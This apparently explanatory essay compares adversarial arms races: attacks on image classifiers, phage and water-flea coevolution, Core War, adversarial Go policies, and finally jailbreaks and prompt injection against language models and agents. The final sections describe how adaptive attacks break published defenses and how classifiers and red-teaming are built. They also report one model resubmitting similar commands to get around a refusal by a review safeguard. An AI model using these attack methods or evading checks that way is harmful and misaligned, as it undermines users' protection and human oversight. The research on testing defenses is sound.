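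Zimmerli and colleagues also measured how much additional training data helps, using 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They attacked the networks with patterns, noise, pasted objects and changes of style, all designed without access to the network. Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 points, while a tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 13.4 points. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger networks also tended to have more data. Data quality mattered too. The most robust network, with an attack success rate of 10.3 percent, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of the one used to train its closest rivals.

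### Thinking for longer

Some AI systems can spend more computation on each answer by reasoning in words first. This makes them more robust to many text attacks, but it has helped less with altered images. OpenAI's o1 vision model failed on 46 percent of the images in one test set, and on 39 percent with the most reasoning the researchers tried.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning helps only when a system can still make sense of the altered image. The researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, an openly available system that answers questions about pictures, with no adversarial training, a little, and a lot. A white-box attacker altered a photograph to make each version repeat an insult written in the image. In some trials the researchers told the system to ignore any writing.

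They measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success. After 300 steps against the most robust version, the loss was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction made almost no difference for the middle version, and the attack on the ordinary version succeeded despite it.

In another test, the attack tried to make LLaVA call a soccer ball a cube. Noise-like changes that left the ball round fooled the ordinary version. To fool the most robust version, the attack had to make the ball look like a box, and the box had to be more convincing when the researchers added a defensive instruction.

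### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some researchers have argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples when its inputs have enough dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites several such papers, including *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* and *Adversarial Spheres*.

A simple version of the geometric argument starts with inputs made of n independent numbers, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a classifier gets a share e of these inputs wrong. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the share of inputs within a distance r of an error is at least

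Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. If e is 1 percent, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and 95 percent lie within 4. Two randomly chosen inputs are typically √(2n) apart, which is 78 when n is 3,072. An attacker can therefore reach an error from half of all inputs by moving just 3 percent of that distance. Making the classifier much more accurate helps surprisingly little. With one error in a million inputs, the distance rises only from 2.33 to 4.75.

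This argument applies to any classifier that makes some errors, including a person. But it relies on inputs spreading out in every direction, which photographs do not do. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. With n = 20, two random inputs would be 6.3 apart, and a change of 2.33 would cover more than a third of that distance. The theorem would no longer imply that a small change is enough to cause an error. Certificates also show that many real photographs have no adversarial example within a certain distance.

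Salvatore and colleagues blame the way networks define their classes. They started with random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still looked like noise to people and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. In a simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid with d of the D possible dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to the region includes the term

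(D − d)/6.

With D = 3,072, this term is 509 for a region with 20 dimensions and only 2 for one with 3,060.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions. The most robust still had about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. In a few classes with especially few dimensions, such as deer with 80, people could recognize some images made from noise. This correlation does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. If the explanation is right, though, adversarial examples result from how current networks learn and are not mathematically necessary.

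A different argument holds that robustness and accuracy conflict. The classifier described earlier averages 10,000 weak clues and is right 99.9 percent of the time until an attacker shifts each clue slightly. If there is also one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time and that the attacker cannot alter, a classifier that has to withstand the attack must ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 95 percent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict is inherent in a similar setting.

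The conclusion depends on how the clues are distributed. If photographs contain enough strong clues to identify everything in them, a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The accuracy losses that Bunzel measured show that current methods do not achieve this, but the losses have shrunk. One CIFAR-10 defense that combines a robust network with an ordinary one is only 4.27 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network.

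### Whether progress has slowed

In the most studied threat model, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the record rose by about 14 points from 2017 to 2020 and 16 points from 2020 to mid-2024, or roughly four points a year. As of July 2026, RobustBench had no entry from after 2024, according to Bunzel.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy. Wang replaced the last stage of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. This raised the robust accuracy of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues from 74.1 to 76.4 percent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7 to 91.9 percent. Wang acknowledges that the new stage obscures the gradient, and designed a special attack to compensate. Designers have often overestimated defenses of this type, so someone else needs to confirm the gain.

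Recent improvements on small networks have also been modest. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its method reached 51.65 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.75 percent for a method from 2025.

Progress was therefore steady until 2024 and has since slowed to about a percentage point a year or less. The best published score is still well below the predicted ceiling of 90 percent, so progress has not clearly stalled, but the scaling formulas suggest that enlarging networks and datasets alone is not a practical way to close the gap. The slowdown may also reflect the field's shift to language models.

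## Contests in which both sides keep adapting: viruses, water fleas, Core War and Go

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed, but a score can stay nearly flat while the opponents change a lot, as in McLean and colleagues' model of ever-faster predators and prey. A time-shift test can reveal that change by matching opponents from different periods. Spottiswoode and Stevens had only old eggshells to work with, but biologists can thaw frozen viruses and hatch decades-old water-flea eggs, and computer scientists can reload any program they saved.

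### How the time-shift test works

Suppose researchers save one attacker and one defender from each of four generations, then let every attacker meet every defender. In an escalation, the attackers' success rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
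| Attacker 3 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker 4 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |

Each generation of attackers and defenders does better than earlier generations against every opponent, but each side still always wins 50 percent of the contests between attackers and defenders of the same generation.

In a cycle that repeats every four generations, the results might be:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
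|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Attacker 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Here attackers do well against the previous generation of defenders, which they have just adapted to. By the fourth generation, attackers can no longer beat the first defenders. Attacker 1 does well against Defender 4 because the defenders have returned to a form that attackers had adapted to before the first generation in the table.

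In both tables, attackers do better against defenders from one generation earlier than against those from one generation later. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) points out that only longer shifts can distinguish escalation from cycling. It calls escalation "arms race dynamics" and cycling "fluctuating selection dynamics".

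They also give a formula for the simplest cycle. Hosts and parasites each come in two forms, and a parasite infects a host whose form matches its own. The frequency of one form swings up and down by an amount A among hosts and A′ among parasites, with the parasites lagging behind. If researchers test parasites that lived D generations after the hosts, average infectivity is

W = ½ + AA′ cos(C − BD),

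where B is 2π divided by the length of the cycle, and C is the lag as an angle, with 2π for a whole cycle. The second table follows this formula with the largest possible swings (A = A′ = ½), a cycle of four generations and a lag of one.

### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has to attach to particular molecules on a bacterium's surface, so the bacterium can escape by altering them. In early laboratory experiments these contests ended quickly, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. The bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, evolved resistance. Sometimes the phages overcame it, and the bacteria evolved resistance again. The contest stopped when the phages could not overcome the latest change. Lenski and Levin concluded that bacteria have the greater evolutionary potential, because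 many different mutations can alter the molecule that a phage needs.

In 2002 Buckling and Rainey described a much longer contest between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages. They grew the two together and regularly transferred a sample to fresh food. Phages from two transfers later infected more of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer. Two transfers are only about 14 bacterial generations, too few to rule out a cycle. But Buckling and Rainey also compared populations up to about 30 transfers apart, and Gandon and colleagues judge those results consistent with escalation.

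*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) followed the same bacterium and phage for longer, over 60 rounds according to a later review, *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*. Over time the escalation slowed, while selection that favored first one type and then another continued throughout and became more important.

A more recent experiment with a different pair of species followed the same course. In *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, escalation lasted from the second transfer to the tenth, and fluctuation from the twelfth to the thirtieth. The timing of the change varies, though. The same paper cites an experiment with three copies of one bacterial community, in which one was escalating while the other two fluctuated.

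### How costs end an escalation

The 2011 study attributes the slowdown to the growing penalty for being a generalist. As an invented example of how this could work, suppose four kinds of phage each kill 10 percent of the bacteria that can't resist them. Resistance to one kind slows a bacterium's growth by 2 percent, and a second, third and fourth resistance slow it by a further 4, 8 and 16 percent. The third resistance is still a net benefit, because it prevents a 10 percent loss and slows growth by only 8 percent. A fourth would slow growth by more than the loss it prevents, so escalation stops at three even if the mutation for a fourth is available.

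Both sides keep changing after that. Every bacterium is vulnerable to the fourth phage, which multiplies, while one of the other three becomes scarce and kills only 1 percent. A bacterium that drops its resistance to the scarce phage gains 8 percent and loses 1. Once most bacteria have dropped it, the scarce phage can return. The average number of resistances stays at about three, but the bacteria keep changing which ones they carry, in a recurring cycle.

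Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, found direct evidence of such drawbacks in individual phages that could infect many kinds of bacteria. When Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, gave bacteria and viruses more nutrients, coevolution shifted away from fluctuating selection. Perhaps a well-fed bacterium can maintain more resistances. But extra nutrients also support denser populations, in which bacteria and viruses meet more often, so the result does not isolate the effect of such drawbacks.

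Phages in the wild may reach the fluctuating stage sooner, or skip escalation. Researchers sampled phages from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees every month for six months. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that the phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past, and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. Under escalation, the oldest bacteria should have been the easiest to infect.

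### Parasites revived from a pond

Water fleas are tiny crustaceans whose dormant eggs sink into the mud and can hatch decades later. *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops infected fleas from reproducing, leaves spores in the same mud. For *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two sediment cores from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut them into 2-centimeter layers. Each layer had taken two to four years to form, and the oldest was at most about 39 years old.

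The researchers hatched fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, the layer below (the fleas' past) and the layer above (their future). After about three and a half weeks, contemporary parasites had infected 65 percent of the fleas on average, past parasites 55 percent and future parasites 57 percent. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11.

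An escalation should have made future parasites the most infective, and so should the cycle in the second table, where attackers do best against defenders from one generation earlier. Decaestecker and colleagues ran simulations to find out why contemporary parasites were the most infective instead. When the simulated test used single generations, parasites from the near future infected the most fleas. But each layer of mud mixes 10 to 20 generations of fleas, and when the simulation averaged over a similar number, contemporary parasites became the most infective.

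Gandon and colleagues argue that the mixing only flattens the curve, and that the distance between the layers decides which parasites do best. If each sample covers G generations, the second term of their formula shrinks by a factor of

[sin(BG/2) / (BG/2)]².

Suppose the parasites lag an eighth of a cycle behind their hosts, each layer covers half a cycle, and neighboring layers are half a cycle apart. With the largest possible swings, contemporary parasites infect 57 percent of hosts, while past and future parasites each infect 43 percent. Contemporary parasites can infect more hosts than both past and future ones only if the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle, so the parasite must be following its host closely. It might do so because it reproduces faster or because its population is more varied.

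The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The first core, with three parasite samples per layer, showed a clear effect of time, but the second, with one per layer, showed no significant overall effect. Three time points are also too few to show an old type coming back.

From the older layers to the newer ones, contemporary parasites became no better at infecting fleas, but they produced steadily more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more. The contest therefore looks like either a cycle or an escalation, depending on which trait one measures.

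An immune system can go through a similar turnover within one person's lifetime. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose plasma from 1990, 13 years after the illness began, could not neutralize either the 1977 or the 1990 form of the virus. A year later, the patient's plasma contained antibodies that neutralized the 1990 form but still not the 1977 one.

### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

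Core War is a game from 1984 in which short programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory and try to make one another crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself to a safer place or scan the memory for enemies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and suggest changes to them. In the first round, the system evolved a warrior to beat a given opponent. In each later round, it evolved a new warrior to beat all the earlier winners, which never changed. The system kept a collection of warriors that behaved differently from one another and drew on these to make new ones, which was meant to keep it from settling on a single strategy.

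A single round produced specialists. The researchers evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human-written ones, but individually they beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average. Each had evolved to defeat a particular opponent, much as some defenses for image classifiers had learned to stop a particular attack.

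The warriors became more general with more rounds. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. The share that an average winner beat or tied rose from round to round, and one of the best winners beat 80 percent outright.

Winners from separate runs also came to have more similar results against the 317, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only when the researchers combined many runs. At the rate they measured, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Change also slowed within each run, partly because of the design. Each new winner joins a growing list of opponents, so each addition changes the next warrior's task less.

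The warriors cycled less when they had to face more old opponents. Kumar and colleagues counted trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. There were 77 percent fewer of these trios when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier winners than when it faced only the last one. Bacteria grow faster if they drop their resistance to a phage they no longer meet. Warriors that still faced an old opponent had nothing to gain by losing the ability to beat it, and the scoring did not directly penalize versatility.

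This makes Core War look closer to convergence than the phage experiments. But the human-written warriors never adapted to the evolved ones, so a high score against them does not show that an evolved warrior would survive a new opponent designed to beat it.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) describes a test of that kind, using simulated influence campaigns and detectors meant to catch them. After the two sides had trained against each other, the researchers froze the detectors and trained new attackers against each one. The share of attacks that the best detector missed rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, to between 18 and 23 percent. For a detector that had trained against opponents in random order, the share rose by 9 to 15 points. A detector trained against only one type of attacker missed 31 percent of new attackers of that type and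 64 percent of another type. The new attackers received little training, so more training might have raised these figures.

Whether the defender keeps learning also matters. *CoDeL* (2026) trains AI agents to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. Attack success fell from 29 to 3 percent over ten rounds when both sides adapted, but rose from 27 to 66 percent when only the attacker did.

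### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. A good player therefore has to recognize which groups are safe. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, does this with a neural network and a search that looks ahead. More search makes it stronger, and it is superhuman at about 64 "visits", or steps of search, per move.

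*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the adversary's win rate as 97.3 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary could still win when KataGo used ten million visits.

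The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it presumably had little practice with such rings. Its mistake resembles the hidden preferences that Enquist and Arak found in small neural networks. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Building a robust defense should be easy in Go. The programs play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and unlike an image classifier, a Go program doesn't have to trade accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness. The weakness is also easy to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses and trained new adversaries against each.

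The first defense came from KataGo's developer, who in December 2022 began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that contained the trap. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. The second defense was adversarial training in nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third defense used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of the type of network in KataGo and similar programs, which combines information from small neighborhoods. No professional-level Go program used a vision transformer yet, so the researchers trained one.

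| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Modified ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
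| KataGo after nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was newly discovered, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The developer added positions from this attack and the modified ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 version was trained on these positions but still lost more than half its games to an adversary that built a larger ring.

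The trap also works on a vision transformer, so it doesn't depend on the network processing the board in small regions. Even the original adversary, which wasn't trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents with its own blind spot is under little pressure to correct it.

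### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary from the nine-round experiment against every version of KataGo in the series, which amounts to a time-shift test. When KataGo used at least 16 visits, each version typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The adversaries did much better against old versions of KataGo than against later ones. These results follow the pattern in the first invented table, except that the adversary usually beat the KataGo of its own round.

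The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively badly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat. If the experiment had ended after one of those rounds, the defense might have looked successful. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat every version in the series. The researchers conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that the KataGo versions they faced were no more robust than the last one.

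All the adversaries in the series used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. People find each variant about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer writes that the number of possible ring positions is combinatorially large, and that an adversary has little pressure to look for others once it has found one that works. So the contest may be closer to what Brockhurst and colleagues call a chase, with the adversary moving to a new variant each time and KataGo following, even though the grid looks like escalation.

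The arms race did not turn into a cycle. KataGo's training data in each round included games from all earlier rounds, so it kept its old defenses. The adversary's training data did not go back as far, but its newer attacks usually worked on older versions of KataGo too.

An arms race could eventually end if there are only finitely many variants to counter. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks would help.

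The nine rounds made it harder for new adversaries to win when KataGo searched deeply. To test the final KataGo, the researchers trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Its training took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo it attacked, including KataGo's original training, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits its win rate stopped rising at 4 percent, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visits. A second separately trained adversary also failed when KataGo searched deeply. But the ninth adversary won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, so more search does not stop every attack.

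No later defense of KataGo appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary. Other games give similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods for two-player games on Street Fighter, a fighting game. It froze each trained player and trained a new opponent against it. In every case the new opponent eventually won more than half the fights, so none of the methods had come close to a stable endpoint.

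### A missing test for image classifiers

Nobody seems to have published a time-shift test of classifier defenses. *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility* (2019) proposes something similar for computer security, placing successive generations of attacks and defenses on a common timeline. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021) comes closer. It used network traffic recorded from 2017 to 2019 at Locked Shields, an exercise in which one team attacks computer networks and others defend them. The researchers trained programs to spot malicious traffic from one year and tested them on traffic from another. They did not know how either side's tactics had changed, so they could not attribute the differences in their results to coevolution.

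Parts of the grid already exist for image classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and others re-evaluated older defenses using new attacks, and the attacks nearly always won. RobustBench tests defenses from many years against one attack program from 2020, and the later defenses have generally done better. Most other combinations are missing, especially tests of abandoned attacks against new defenses, which would reveal any cycle.

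To fill in the grid, researchers would have to decide what to freeze. A frozen phage is a complete attacker, but an adaptive attack also depends on the person who designs it. If researchers saved only the altered images, or only the program that made them, old attacks would look weaker than they were, because nobody would be adapting them to the new defense. AI agents that write their own attacks could solve this problem, because researchers could save an agent from each year and let it adapt to every defense in turn.

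## Safeguards on language models

An attacker can send a language model any text, whereas a Go adversary can only make legal moves. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in an email or on a web page. An agent that reads the message or page for its user then follows them, perhaps by forwarding private files or making a payment.

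Safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections are recognizers. To stop jailbreaks, a safeguard has to separate requests the model should answer from those it should refuse. To stop prompt injections, it has to tell the user's instructions from a stranger's, much as a drongo has to tell her own eggs from a cuckoo's. It can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a legitimate request. A filter strict enough to catch every dangerous question about toxins would also turn away many doctors and students.

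### Twelve defenses, four kinds

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions re-tested twelve published defenses for language models, as others had done with defenses for image classifiers. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

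| Kind of defense | How it works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text reminds the model of its task or discourages harmful answers | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training | The model practices on a collection of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier checks text going into or out of the model | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
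| Secret knowledge | A hidden test checks whether some text has changed the model's behavior | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Static attacks had made the defenses look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1 percent of the time against two of the prompting defenses and 2 percent against one of the specially trained models. The team points out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images, rather than on fresh attacks, failed in the same way.

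The secret tests resemble egg signatures, since they depend on information the attacker is supposed to lack. One of them gave little protection even while secret. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These rates show that the defenses can fail, but not how much effort an attacker needs. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they considered a defense insecure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break it in a day. When they attacked the filters, their program also received the filter's score for each attempt, which a real attacker might not get.

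More than 500 people tried to break the defenses in an online contest. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The comparison favors people, because many contestants could try each task, but the result still contrasts with attacks on image classifiers, where automated methods do better than people.

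### Attacks on agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on two agents built from small language models. In each of 100 test cases, an agent read text containing an instruction to harm its user or steal the user's data. Without a defense, one agent followed the instruction 56 percent of the time and the other 9 percent. For the first agent, the best defense lowered the rate to about 12 percent.

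The researchers then optimized the planted text against each defense, using full access to the agents' weights. The attacks now succeeded more than half the time against every defense tested on either agent. One detector that had caught 61 percent of the ordinary attacks caught 1 percent of the optimized attacks on the first agent and 10 percent on the second.

The second agent therefore did much worse with a defense than without one, but only because the attack was much stronger. The main comparison doesn't show how an undefended agent would have done against equally optimized text, so some of the defenses may have helped a little. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary work.

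Larger and more recent models resist simple attacks better. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read each reply and change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender started afresh each round. Depending on the defender, attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of first rounds but in 8.3 to 19.0 percent of contests that could run to 15 rounds.

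Some of that increase may come simply from having more tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1 percent and n = 15, this is 14 percent. An attacker who learned nothing from the replies could therefore achieve much of the published success rates, and those rates do not show how much adapting to the replies added.

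A single attacker can also miss many successful attacks. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct ones as the best model alone. Two defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had similar overall failure rates of 8.3 and 11.1 percent, yet in one scenario Opus failed 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7 percent. Each scenario had few contests, so the true rates could be anywhere from 36 to 80 percent for Opus and from 1 to 30 percent for GPT-5.4.

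*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 published ones, and proposes such automated research as a minimum test for new defenses.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic guards its Claude models with separate classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training examples come from a written set of rules. An early version refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs.

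*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that uses less computation. In the first stage, a very simple classifier checks the numbers a language model computes internally while writing an answer for signs of harmful content, which adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second, so the first can be highly sensitive without annoying users. The classifiers also judge each answer together with the question. Anthropic's earlier system judged answers on their own, which some attacks exploited.

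During a month of trials on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Some of these were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate should be slightly lower. When the team rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent, so the new design doesn't account for most of the drop from 0.38 percent.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. An attack counted as a "high-risk" flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

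| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check of the model's internal numbers, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

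Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and no attack worked on all eight questions. These results are encouraging, but the numbers of flaws are small. At the first version's rate, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, so luck could explain the difference between versions. The questions and the payments to testers also changed.

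Paid testers may not be the strongest attackers. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the third version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Evading a classifier can make a model's answers less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

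*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two later models with 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks that disguised the wording of a request almost always failed. Adaptive attacks, which kept revising their attempts, accounted for most of the remaining successes.

### Retraining and continuous testing

Developers can repair a system after an attack, which a host bird can't do within her lifetime. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's web-browsing agent so that engineers can fix them before anyone exploits them.

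OpenAI has since built a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, into the training of its main models. OpenAI says training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of its largest training runs of that kind. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red learns by playing against a variety of defending models, which train at the same time. Both sides therefore keep what they learn, unlike in the adversarial training of image classifiers. The variety of defenders may also help avoid the kind of shared blind spot that KataGo seems to have acquired by playing itself.

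On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress in September 2026. Among GPT-Red's attacks that planted instructions in outside material, the share that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

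The improvement was smaller against attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied 1,810 prompt injections from contests held earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were equally likely to work, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.6 and 2.1 percent, a 3.5-fold reduction. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, although the two tests also differ in other ways. Gray Swan's attacks were also fixed in advance, so attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often.

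OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card explains that the attacks in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from programs instructed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. Astra's high scores are more convincing because half of those attacks came from a program that had played no part in its training. Astra also did better than its predecessors when OpenAI tested it with adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training.

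According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also checked its new model, Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This should make a recurring cycle less likely, since a model that had lost an old defense would fail the check. OpenAI also says that a UK government institute began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025, as part of an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one product launch.

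Repairing a safeguard can take time, and access to the model may be restricted in the meantime. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. Anthropic restored worldwide access on July 1, after the jailbreak was fixed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

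A defender can also accept that an agent will sometimes obey the wrong instructions, and restrict what it can do. OpenAI's agents have a confirmation policy, which tells them to get the user's approval before certain actions, including some purchases and messages. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol did something unintended in 18.8 percent of tasks without the policy and 8.0 percent with it. In tests for unauthorized transactions, the rate fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy, and its overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

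Another safeguard, Auto-review, uses a second model to check certain commands before they run outside a closed-off part of the computer. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of test runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, while Astra did so in none.

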